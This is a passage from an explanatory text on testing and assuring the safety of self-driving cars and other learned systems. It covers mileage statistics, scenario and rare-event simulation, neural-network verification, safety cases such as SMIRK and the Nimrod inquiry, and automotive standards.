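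Later work has mostly tried to reduce needless questions. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) gives the language model worked examples of how to reason about similar ambiguous or unsafe instructions. These examples made the model's prediction sets smaller while keeping the statistical guarantee. *LAP* (Mullen and Manocha, 2024) also checks whether each option is possible and safe in the scene before the robot decides whether to ask. In tests on a real robot, LAP needed over 33% less human help than earlier methods at a 70% success rate. That rate would be far too low for a robot that handles knives or medicines, and a higher target would bring back many of the questions.

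## Testing before release

The most direct way to measure how often a machine causes accidents is to operate it and count them. Serious accidents are so rare that this takes an enormous amount of operation, so makers also test their systems on chosen scenarios and in simulation, and try to prove some properties mathematically.

### Miles without a death

Suppose a car kills someone at an average rate of $\lambda$ per mile, and every mile carries the same independent risk. The probability that it drives $n$ miles without a death is then

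$$(1-\lambda)^n\approx e^{-\lambda n}$$

The test is convincing if a car with an unacceptable rate would probably fail it. For 95% confidence, such a car must have at most a 5% chance of passing, which gives

$$n=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda}\approx\frac{3}{\lambda}$$

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, calculates that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. Fleets have grown since, and 3,000 cars driving ten hours a day at the same speed would need only about a year. But a fleet that size is already a commercial service, so the evidence would arrive after release.

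The test is also hard to pass. A car exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a 5% chance of passing. To pass nine times out of ten, a car would have to be about 28 times safer than human drivers. A test that allows one death needs 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock estimate that measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

Crashes of all kinds are much easier to test for. Police-reported crashes happen about 190 times per 100 million miles, so 1.6 million crash-free miles would support a claim that a car matches human drivers. But a car that rarely has minor crashes could still fail to see pedestrians at night, so a low crash rate doesn't establish a low death rate.

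The car industry's standard on inadequate designs uses the same formula to decide when a road test can stop. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) adds that the test must cover the relevant situations, for example through the choice of routes. Even 275 million miles on dry motorways would be poor evidence of how safely a car drives past a school.

### Adding earlier evidence

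Engineers usually have reasons to trust a car before it has driven far, such as a backup controller they have checked thoroughly. A Bayesian argument expresses this trust as a probability and updates it with the test results. But a full Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible death rate, and nobody can justify so many numbers.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, mainly require one belief, a probability $\theta$ that the rate is no higher than some ambitious goal $\varepsilon$. Many sets of probabilities fit that belief, and they use whichever gives the least confidence at the end. If nobody dies, the worst case is that the rate is either exactly $\varepsilon$ or just above the claimed limit $p$. After $n$ miles, the confidence that the rate is within the limit is

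$$C=\frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}+(1-\theta)e^{-pn}}$$

Suppose developers aim to make a car 100 times safer than human drivers, but claim only that it is as safe as human drivers. Confidence in that claim reaches 95% after 69 million miles if $\theta=90\%$, and after 476 million miles if $\theta=10\%$.

The requirement is as low as 69 million miles because the test only has to raise confidence from 90% to 95%. Most of the argument therefore depends on whatever justified the 90%. If that was an optimistic reading of simulation results, driving 69 million miles will do little to reveal the mistake. By the same method, one death during the test would raise the requirement to about 1.6 billion miles, because a death is much more likely if the car was never as safe as its makers believed.

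Zhao and colleagues warn that the assumptions that give the most pessimistic average death rate differ from those that give the least confidence that the rate is below a limit. Using one set in place of the other produces results that are too optimistic.

Poor records can have the same effect. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a runtime monitor that made 50,000 decisions with two false alarms and two missed dangers. A log that recorded only "four errors" could mean that the monitor missed anywhere from zero to four dangers. The paper shows that even cautious use of such logs can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions.

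### Choosing scenarios

Most miles are uneventful, so a road test spends nearly all its time on situations any competent car can handle. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) describes this problem. Scenario-based testing instead puts the car directly into difficult situations. Each scenario is a short episode with a few adjustable values, such as the distance and relative speed at which another car cuts in.

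Driving logs show which values occur in real traffic. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate how hard the car would have to brake when another vehicle cuts in, for each combination of distance and speed, and compare this with how hard human drivers brake in recorded cut-ins. They leave out combinations that are trivial or impossible to survive, and choose more test cases from the dangerous ones, where a small change is more likely to turn a pass into a crash.

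The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), applies the method to Autoware, an open-source driving system. The researchers simulated 14 driving skills and ran each case three times. One collision was enough to fail a skill. Autoware passed six of the 14. The table shows some of the results.

| Skill | Cases | Runs with a collision |
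|---|---|---|
| Respond to a car cutting in | 36 | 0% |
| Respond to a pedestrian at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% |
| Turn left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 3% |
| Respond to an oncoming car in its lane | 51 | 71% |
| Respond to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% |

The researchers chose hard cases, so these percentages are not crash rates. They also gave Autoware the exact position of every object, so a failure to detect the pedestrian cannot explain the last row. The contrast with the second row suggests a weakness like the one in Tempe, where Uber's software did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks.

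Crash records provide test situations that ordinary logs rarely contain. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes tools in which a language model turns traffic rules or crash reports into structured descriptions. Conventional software can check these descriptions before a simulator uses them, which matters because a language model can misread a report. Hazard analysis adds situations that may never have happened. For example, "pulling over is hazardous if someone is under the car" directly gives a test with a dummy under the car, which Cruise's software would presumably have failed.

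Because no list of scenarios is complete, testers need a way to judge what is missing. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two measures by de Gelder and colleagues. The first estimates how much of the operational design domain the recorded driving covers, and the second estimates how much of that driving fits a category on the list. The second measure could be high even if nobody had recorded driving in snow, so a car tested against the list could still be unprepared for it.

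In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) assume that one category of traffic scenario is still unseen, assume how common it is, and calculate how many recordings it would take to see every category at least once. If the unseen category occurs once in 10,000 recordings, the same formula as for deaths gives 30,000 recordings for a 95% chance of seeing it. Seeing all of 100 such categories with the same probability would take about 76,000 recordings.

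The answer depends on how often each kind of situation is assumed to occur, and kinds that are rare individually can be common together. If 10,000 kinds of situation each occurred once in 10 million recordings, testers would have seen almost none of them, yet one recording in 1,000 would contain one.

Searching for the boundary between success and failure is more useful than counting how many of a network's units the tests have activated. Zheng and colleagues cite evidence that raising this count doesn't necessarily find more faults. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (He, Schumann and Yu, 2022) describes a search for the boundary with a simulated aircraft that a neural network steered along a runway. The testing software learned from each run which starting positions were likely to succeed, then chose new ones near the boundary. With a limit of 40 feet from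 the centre line, about half the runs succeeded. Starting to the left of the line worked much better than starting to the right, a difference that tests starting only on the line would have missed.

### Simulating rare crashes

Testing a car on a list of scenarios can reveal weaknesses, but it doesn't measure how often the car will crash. Repeated simulations of ordinary traffic can estimate that rate, but this is slow when crashes are rare. If a crash has probability $p$ per run, the relative error of an estimate from $N$ runs is about $1/\sqrt{Np}$. Estimating a one-in-a-million crash probability with a relative error of 10% therefore requires $Np = 100$, or 100 million runs.

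Importance sampling makes dangerous behaviour more common in the simulation and then corrects for the change. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of traffic behaviour $x$ in normal traffic and $q(x)$ its probability in the altered simulation. The estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{P(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\mathbf 1[\text{crash in run } i]$$

where the last term is 1 if the run ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. Suppose the driver ahead brakes violently in 1 run in 10,000, and the car under test then crashes 1% of the time, so that $p$ is one in a million. If the simulator makes the driver brake violently in half the runs, 1 run in 200 ends in a crash, and each crash counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The average is still one in a million, but a relative error of 10% now takes only about 20,000 runs.

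The saving depends on making the behaviour that leads to crashes more common in the tests. Suppose the car also has a fault that causes a crash in one in a million runs with normal braking. The true crash rate would be twice as high, but 20,000 runs would have only about a 1% chance of showing the fault. The testers would report half the true rate, with a small margin of error.

In a long simulated drive, the correction is a product of ratios, one for each time step. If the simulator altered every vehicle at every step, these products would vary so much that a few runs would dominate the estimate. Liu and colleagues therefore alter only one vehicle at a time. They multiply each manoeuvre's probability in normal traffic by the estimated probability that it would cause a crash, add up the results for each vehicle, and alter the one with the highest total. The crash estimate comes from a model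 of human driving, so it could overlook manoeuvres that only a machine would mishandle.

In about 3,500 simulated laps of a test site, Autoware crashed roughly once every 330 miles, about 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. Crashes were so frequent that plain simulation could have measured the rate to within 10% in about 33,000 miles, so this was an easy test of the method. The laps also uncovered faults that nobody had thought to test for. In one small roundabout, Autoware got stuck if another vehicle edged in at a particular relative position. The developers fixed this after Liu and colleagues reported it.

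This work builds on a 2023 method by Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues, which made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. They used machine learning to train the surrounding vehicles to challenge the car being tested. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site, they removed uneventful stretches from the training data and kept the dangerous moments.

Newer simulators generate traffic with learned models. *CrashDojo* (Jing, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses crash statistics and the road layout to choose which vehicle will cause trouble and how, for example by cutting in. That choice stays fixed, but the vehicle's path adapts every half second to what the car under test does. Jing, Tang and colleagues tried it with five planners on 200 recorded scenes. Compared with an earlier generator, it caused at least as many of the intended collisions in three of four comparisons. In all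 four, the vehicles chosen to cause trouble were less likely to hit bystanders or leave the road. *CrashDojo* doesn't weight collisions by their probability in real traffic, so it can find weaknesses but can't estimate a crash rate.

A generated world can also contain impossible events, and a crash caused by one does not show a fault in the car. *WM-Cov* (2026) proposes counting only valid runs. Testing may stop when recent runs have added little coverage and few new kinds of failure, and the failure rate is known precisely enough.

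Importance sampling can also be used for software agents. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) alter a language model's weights so that a rare sequence of actions becomes common, then correct the probability estimate for the change. They tested this on events as rare as one in a billion, in models with up to 2.6 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

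### Checking the simulator

A simulator's crash rate is reliable only if its simulated traffic is realistic. Liu and colleagues compared their simulator with five years of crash data from Michigan. Simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 for real drivers, and the mix of crash types was similar.

The method creates crashes by making simulated drivers briefly overlook a neighbouring vehicle, and it adjusts the probabilities of these errors until the crashes match real statistics. Close agreement with those statistics therefore shows mainly that the adjustment worked. Correctly predicting crashes in a city whose data were not used in the adjustment would be stronger evidence that the simulator is realistic. Even then, simulated drivers might not react to a self-driving vehicle as real drivers would, since the crash data come from people reacting to people.

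Another check is to repeat simulated tests with a real car. Liu and colleagues drove a car running Autoware around the real test site, where it responded to virtual vehicles, and they saw a variety of crashes consistent with those in the simulation. But they again gave the software the objects' exact positions, so neither test shows how the car would handle glare or a dirty lens, and a simulator that is good enough for testing planning may still be useless for testing cameras.

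They also used a robotic dummy car and a dummy child to test a Tesla running Full Self-Driving, which passed all ten cases. The test showed that outsiders can test a commercial car without the maker's help, but ten passes are weak evidence of safety. Even if the cases had been a random sample, a car that failed a quarter of the time would have had about a 6% chance of passing them all.

### Proofs about neural networks

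Each test covers one case. Formal verification instead proves that a network's output has some property for every input in a stated set, usually by calculating limits on each unit's output.

For example, a network might receive the distance $d$ to an obstacle and output a braking command of $2h_1+h_2$, where $h_1=\max(0,4-d)$ and $h_2=\max(0,d-1)$. For distances from 1 to 2 metres, $h_1$ is between 2 and 3 and $h_2$ is between 0 and 1, so the command is at least 4. The true minimum is 5, but the calculation gives only 4 because it assumes both units can be at their lowest at once. Splitting the range at 1.5 metres and repeating the calculation for each half raises the proven minimum to 4.5, and further splits bring it closer to 5.

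Large networks have many more units and inputs, so the number of splits can grow enormously. Researchers had an early success with ACAS Xu, a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system whose networks each had five inputs and 300 hidden units. According to Zheng and colleagues, current tools can handle realistic networks for control and perception, including some that label every part of an image. Researchers have also verified an emergency braking controller together with a model of the car's motion. Zheng and colleagues consider it impractical to prove that a whole large language or vision model is correct, and recommend verifying the simpler components around it.

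A typical proof for an image classifier shows that the label "pedestrian" stays the same as long as no pixel of a certain photograph changes by more than a small amount. This rules out errors due to slight noise. It doesn't cover the same person turning sideways or opening an umbrella, because either would change many pixels by a lot.

Engineers can't prove that a network detects every pedestrian without defining exactly which images contain one, and nobody has such a definition. It would have to cover cases such as a person whose foot is just visible behind a van, or a reflection in a shop window. Engineers who had such a definition would hardly need a learned model. Proofs work better for controllers and safety filters than for perception because they involve quantities that are easy to define, such as the distance to an obstacle.

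### What to repeat after an update

All this evidence applies only to the version that the engineers tested. If they retrain a network to get better at recognising school buses, they change weights that it also uses for other objects, so it may get worse at recognising bicycles. Under the earlier assumptions, if a company with 3,000 cars updated its software every month, each version would drive about 22 million miles, far short of 275 million.

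Some evidence from an old version may still apply to a new one. Zhao and colleagues consider a car whose old version drove 69 million miles without a death, which in their earlier example was enough to claim it is as safe as human drivers. The distance the new version must drive to support the same claim depends on how sure the engineers are that it is no worse than the old one.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
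|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles that the old version needed from scratch. This is because the engineers had 90% confidence that the old version met its ambitious goal, but for the new version they rely only on the weaker belief that it is probably no worse than the old one. They could make a separate argument for the new version, but they would then have to justify the 90% confidence again.

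*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a change of season. In its example, bad conditions made up 14% of autumn and winter scenarios but only 9% of spring and summer ones, which supports 90% confidence that the warmer half of the year is no more dangerous. In that case, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios could replace only about 120 summer ones. The paper leaves software updates to future work. Updates are harder to judge. Weather records can show that summer is milder, but nothing comparable shows in advance that a retrained network has no new weakness.

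Engineers can get some of that evidence by running both versions on the same scenarios, which is easy in simulation. They should include scenarios the developers have not seen, since developers who keep adjusting the software until it passes a known list may fix only those cases. When a network's weights change, engineers have to redo any proofs about it, the calibration of its confidence scores, and the thresholds of any detector that uses its features. Tests of the brakes or a separate backup controller can remain valid if the update doesn't change the inputs those parts receive or how soon they must respond.

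## Building and checking a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that connects evidence to the conclusion that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a new car, the evidence may include simulation results, proofs about a backup controller and records of thousands of braking tests. Engineers wrote safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft long before they wrote any for machine learning.

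*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines the main parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the detector finds 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres". Evidence is a record that establishes a fact, such as a test result. An argument is the reasoning that leads from evidence or smaller claims to a larger claim. An assumption is something the argument relies on without proving. A defeater is a reason the argument might fail, such as discovering that some test images were also used in training.

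### A case for a pedestrian detector

Complete safety cases for learned components are rarely public. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. When SMIRK's radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an autoencoder checks whether the detected pedestrian looks like those in the training data. If so, the car brakes as hard as it can. The table gives a much shortened version of the case.

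| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The detector is acceptably safe on rural roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h |
| Argument | It can cause harm by missing a pedestrian or by making the car brake for something else, so it is acceptably safe if both are rare enough |
| Claim 1 | It finds at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres |
| Evidence for claim 1 | It found the pedestrian in 149,214 of 152,186 test images (98.0%) |
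| Claim 2 | It makes at most one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 metres |
| Evidence for claim 2 | It made 23 false detections in 158,066 test images (0.15 per 1,000) |
| Assumption | Every pedestrian is upright |

Borg and colleagues give 94.4% for the first result because they divide by all the images, including those without a pedestrian.

The assumption fails if someone has fallen over in the road. The network was not designed to recognise a person lying down, and even if it did recognise one, the autoencoder might reject the image as unfamiliar. In most of the systems described so far, an unfamiliar input makes the machine more cautious, but here it stops the car from braking. The autoencoder also makes the system miss more upright pedestrians. In the test images within 80 metres, it cut false detections from 330 to 23 but raised the number of missed pedestrians from 210 to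 2,972.

*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* distinguishes doubts about a safety case's context, its evidence and its reasoning. The fallen pedestrian raises a doubt about context. The evidence for claim 2 is doubtful because the simulator's only other objects were simple shapes such as cones and pyramids, so the tests don't show how SMIRK would respond to a deer or a road sign. The reasoning is doubtful because good detection doesn't always prevent a collision. In 2 of 25 simulated scenarios with pedestrians, SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity and the car still hit the person, once at almost its full speed of 16 m/s.

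Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes. One SMIRK requirement allows the detector to miss a pedestrian in two or more of five consecutive images in at most 1% of such sequences, but the results apply a limit of 3%. The complete detector's rate was 2.3%, so the safety case reports a pass even though the detector failed the requirement as written.

### Finding the hazards

The argument in the table works only if missed pedestrians and needless braking are the only important hazards. Borg and colleagues identified these two hazards in a workshop, and a safety case normally starts with a hazard analysis of this kind.

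The older methods look for faults. Failure mode and effects analysis lists the ways each part can break and works out the consequences. Fault tree analysis starts with an accident and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. For example, if a car loses its brakes only when two independent channels fail, engineers multiply the channels' failure probabilities to get the probability of losing the brakes. These methods suit hardware well because engineers know how often a valve or a cable breaks.

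The safety engineer Nancy Leveson and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which also covers accidents in which nothing breaks. Analysts first list the harms to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of controllers, including people, with the commands each one gives and the feedback it receives. For each command, they consider four ways it could be unsafe, then look for the causes. Here is how this could work for SMIRK's command to brake.

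| How the command is unsafe | Possible cause with no broken part |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The autoencoder rejects a person lying in the road |
| Given when not needed | The network mistakes an animal for a child |
| Given too late | The radar first detects a running person at 20 metres |
| Stopped too soon | The person moves out of the camera's view while still in danger |

In the Tempe crash, Uber's software reported no fault, so an analysis of broken sensors would not have revealed the problem. An STPA of the braking command would have required analysts to consider what happens if the command comes too late, and Uber had deliberately delayed braking by one second.

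STPA doesn't give probabilities, and analysts can still overlook a cause. So engineers have good reason to use it alongside fault trees, which can show how often broken parts would lead to the same unsafe command.

### The AMLAS method for learned components

A hazard analysis produces requirements for the whole system, such as "stop at every stop sign". Engineers then have to turn these into requirements for a neural network and its data. Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) for this purpose. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) explains its six stages, partly with the example of a stop-sign detector.

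1. **Scope.** Engineers describe the system, its surroundings and the component's role, then set safety requirements that would apply to any technology. The detector must find stop signs within 80 metres in 95% of video frames, report a sign that isn't there in under 1% of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.
2. **Requirements for the model.** Engineers translate these into properties they can measure. The example uses a minimum of 0.90 for mean average precision, a score that reflects missed, false and misplaced detections. The model must also reach it in stated ranges of rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign.
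3. **Data.** They specify and collect data that are relevant to the place of use, complete, accurately labelled and balanced between the different cases.
4. **Learning.** They train the model, record their choices and test it on data set aside for development.
5. **Verification.** They test it on data that had no influence on training, or prove some of its properties. SMIRK's developers kept child pedestrians out of their earlier tests and used them at this stage. The detector found 99.4% of them within 80 metres.
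6. **Deployment.** They install the model in the full system, test that system in realistic scenarios and record the errors they expect in use.

Each of the six stages of AMLAS adds a part of the argument, and engineers may have to return to an earlier stage if they find a problem late. The stages together involve 34 documents, data sets and other items. Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS for SMIRK and produced a large safety case, even though their simulated road had at most one pedestrian and no other traffic.

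It is easiest to make a serious mistake when translating safety requirements into numbers. If engineers measured the 95% across all stop signs, a detector could meet the target while missing one sign in 20 in every frame where it appears. At ten frames a second, a false detection rate just under 1% would mean about one false stop sign every ten seconds. That rate would be acceptable only if another component ignored isolated detections, so the safety case also has to cover that component. Paterson and colleagues recommend that experts review the translated requirements, or that engineers simulate a system that only just meets them and check whether it is safe.

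### UL 4600 and indicators after release

AMLAS covers one learned component, while the standard UL 4600 covers a whole autonomous product, including its hardware, software and sensors. According to UL, the standard prescribes the topics a safety case must address. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that it gives criteria for assessing a safety case but doesn't prescribe the case itself. The scope in UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes the standard's requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, and says that design teams are expected to add to its lists of things to consider.

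Those lists can still remind a team of something it would have forgotten. The third edition, released in March 2023, added requirements on behaviour after an incident, according to UL Solutions' *UL 4600 Edition 3 Updates Incorporate Autonomous Trucking*. Seven months later, a Cruise car hit a pedestrian and then dragged her as it pulled over.

UL 4600 also introduced safety performance indicators, which test the argument once the product is in use. Each indicator attaches a measurement and a limit to a claim. If the measurement crosses the limit, the claim is false and the safety case needs to be corrected, even if nobody has been hurt. Lagging indicators count harm or failures that have already happened, such as crashes. Leading indicators give earlier warning, for example by counting low-confidence classifications.

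An indicator for SMIRK's first claim could be the share of pedestrians it misses. On a real road, nobody labels the images, so the car would need another way to count misses. If it first recognised someone standing on an open road at 20 metres, it could count the earlier images of that person as misses. But it would record no misses for a pedestrian it never recognised, so the indicator would understate the share missed.

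### Confidence as a number

A reviewer may accept every step of an argument and still want to know how strong the evidence is. Subjective logic expresses this with three numbers that add up to one: belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$. With $r$ observations in favour of a claim and $s$ against it, the usual formulas are

$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+2},\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+2},\qquad u=\frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

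Without other information, half the uncertainty counts in the claim's favour, so the estimated probability is $b+u/2$.

| Test result | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 successes in 10 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 900 successes in 1,000 | 0.898 | 0.100 | 0.002 | 0.899 |

Both tests have a success rate of 90%, but the second leaves far less uncertainty.

Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, use subjective logic to update a safety case during operation. Their example is a network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956. They then added uncertainty to allow for doubts about the test data.

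During operation, a monitor examines ten frames at a time and counts a violation whenever the network misses at least half the nearby cones in a frame. The updated opinion about the claim is

$$\omega'_c=\neg\,\omega_{\text{SPI}}\boxtimes(\omega_c\oplus\omega_{\text{SPI}})$$

Here $\omega_c$ is the earlier opinion and $\omega_{\text{SPI}}$ is the opinion based on the ten frames. The operation $\oplus$ combines the two bodies of evidence, which reduces uncertainty. The operation $\boxtimes$ then moves belief to disbelief in proportion to the evidence of violations ($\neg$ swaps belief and disbelief). Confidence therefore grows slowly while there are no violations and drops immediately after one, which is more cautious than adding up successes and failures.

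In a simulated drive, the network missed several cones, probably because they partly hid one another. Belief in the claim fell immediately and then slowly recovered. In another scenario, which had no violations, belief rose. After a short night drive, some uncertainty remained because there were few observations.

The case study shows that the formula behaves as designed, but not that the resulting number is a good guide to safety. A network that missed 40% of the cones in every frame would never cause a violation, so confidence in it would keep rising. The initial belief has a similar problem because it is close to the share of cones found, so it would be about 0.96 whether the requirement was to find 90% of cones or 99%. The monitor also relied on the simulator for the position of every cone. *Addressing uncertainty* warns more generally that numerical confidence in an argument depends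 on input values that are partly a matter of judgement.

In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) keep a separate opinion for each kind of situation. They tested a detector on 10,000 images from a public driving dataset. The table shows some of the results for detecting people.

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated share found | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% | 0.0001 |
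| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58% | 0.005 |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% | 0.083 |

The overall figure hides the poor result in fog. The estimate for fog is rough because it is based on only 22 people, but chance is unlikely to explain the poor result. If the detections were independent, a detector that found 65% of people would find five or fewer of 22 less than once in 10,000 tries. Several of the 22 may have been in the same image, which would weaken this evidence. Herd, Kelly and Trapp sensibly suggest either restricting use in such conditions or collecting more data there.

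Their method becomes harder to use as engineers distinguish more conditions. Ten conditions with three levels each give 59,049 situations, and most would have little or no data. The method also gives old observations as much weight as new ones, so a detector that has recently got worse could keep a good score for a long time.

### Company safety cases

Outsiders can see much less of a commercial safety case than of SMIRK's. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes how Waymo builds its safety case. The top claim is that the service poses no unreasonable risk. Waymo divides the hazards into those from the vehicle's design, its driving behaviour and the running of the service, and sets criteria for judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The paper explicitly presents methods, not results, and is not the safety case itself, so readers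 can judge whether Waymo's approach is sensible but not whether the evidence meets the criteria.

Waymo (2025) later announced that the testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme. The auditors reviewed policies, interviewed staff and confirmed that the programme followed an industry guideline and an international standard. This is useful evidence that Waymo follows a serious process. But by Waymo's description, TÜV SÜD audited how the company manages and assesses its safety case, not whether the cars are safe.

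TÜV SÜD also confirmed that Waymo's remote assistance followed industry best practice, as Waymo announced in November 2025. The next month, requests for help overwhelmed Waymo's agents during the San Francisco blackout, and in January an agent wrongly told a car that a school bus had no active signals. An audit against best practice can miss such weaknesses if the practice doesn't cover them.

Aurora publishes the framework of claims it uses to build safety cases for driverless trucks. Its case for driverless trucks that customers own and operate has about 550 claims, and Aurora assigns each to a team that must produce the evidence. Some of this evidence is about the product, and some is about whether staff follow the company's processes. Evidence about processes may include informal internal audits, according to Aurora's *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring*. Aurora reports in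 *Guiding the Industry* that it has completed safety cases for several releases. Outsiders can look for missing claims in the framework, but they can't check the evidence behind each claim.

### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod inquiry

People who write a safety case usually want to conclude that the system is safe. Leveson has criticised safety cases for encouraging confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge the problem and hope that publishing Waymo's method will reduce it. Publication makes it harder to change the method quietly, but readers still can't tell whether the company left out unfavourable results.

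The best-known example of a flawed safety case is the one for the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had recently prepared the aircraft's safety case for the Ministry of Defence. The public inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave reported in 2009 that the case had missed the key dangers, including the fire risk from a hot-air duct close to fuel. Those involved had generally assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, so they treated the work as a paperwork exercise. A proper hazard analysis could have revealed the danger before the accident.

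The Haddon-Cave inquiry recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, so that the people responsible for the aircraft could understand and use them. It also proposed the name "risk case" to draw attention to what could go wrong. A case with hundreds of claims goes against that advice, though the case for a driverless truck may need many of those claims.

Independent review is the usual remedy for bias, but the inquiry into the Nimrod case found that its independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ, had failed to check the work properly. Reviewers need access to the evidence and enough time to examine it. If five of 550 claims were wrong, a reviewer who checked 50 at random would miss all five about 60% of the time. The truck developer Torc reports that its outside assessor reviews the evidence for each claim, which is a stronger check than auditing only the process.

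Another remedy is to require people to search for defeaters and record how they dealt with each one. For SMIRK, "a person may be lying in the road" would then stay in the case as an open problem until someone tested it or restricted where the system could be used. This works best if the people searching gain nothing from an early release, since a team in a hurry may list only the objections it can answer.

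Safety performance indicators are useful because data from the road can show that a safety case is wrong. But a company that chooses its own limits can set them too loosely, as with the cone detector that could miss 40% of cones without violating its limit. Companies should therefore fix the limits before release and have someone outside the project check both the limits and the measurements.

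## Standards and approval in four industries

A company can set its own safety limits and hire its own reviewers, but in most industries it also has to satisfy a regulator. Regulators often rely on standards, which are technical documents that experts from industry, government and research agree on. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law or a customer requires it.

### Faults, inadequate designs and learned models

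IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronic systems that protect people, such as a chemical plant's emergency shutdown system. ISO 26262 adapts it to cars. Both cover faults, including random hardware failures and mistakes in design or code.

Engineers who follow ISO 26262 first rate each hazard's severity (1 to 3), how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters (1 to 4), and how hard it would be for the people involved to avoid harm (1 to 3). In effect, a total of 10 gives the strictest level, D, and totals of 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A.

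Suppose a steering fault could kill someone on almost any trip, but about 95% of drivers could correct it. The fault scores 3 + 4 + 2 = 9, which is level C. In a car without a driver, nobody can correct it, so the last rating rises to 3 and the fault becomes level D. The usual target at that level is less than one dangerous hardware failure per 100 million hours. The invented car that lost both braking channels once in 200,000 hours would miss this target by a factor of 500.

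ISO 21448 covers cases where a car's design is inadequate even though nothing has malfunctioned. It sorts scenarios by whether the engineers know about them and whether the car handles them safely.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Following a car on a dry road by day | Driving into low sun that blinds the camera |
| Unknown | An odd trailer that nobody tested but the car detects | A person in a costume that the car doesn't recognise |

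Engineers use analysis and testing to find unknown unsafe scenarios. They then improve the design or restrict where the car may drive, so that fewer known scenarios are unsafe. Finally, they must argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Unknown unsafe scenarios are the hardest part, because engineers can only estimate how many there are.

Neither standard explains in detail how to check a learned model. In ordinary software, engineers can trace a requirement such as "brake if an obstacle is closer than 20 metres" to a few lines of code. A reviewer can read those lines and check them with two tests, one on either side of the limit. In a neural network, no line of code corresponds to "recognise a pedestrian", because the behaviour depends on millions of weights learned in training.

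Safety standards for software often require tests that execute every line or branch of the code. But a program that runs a neural network usually does the same multiplications for every image, so a single photograph can execute nearly all of the code. Full test coverage would therefore show almost nothing about whether the network recognises people.

Two newer documents address this gap. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the two car standards to learned components. It covers the components' safety requirements, training data, testing, assurance argument and monitoring in use. A PAS is a specification that ISO publishes early and must replace or withdraw within six years.

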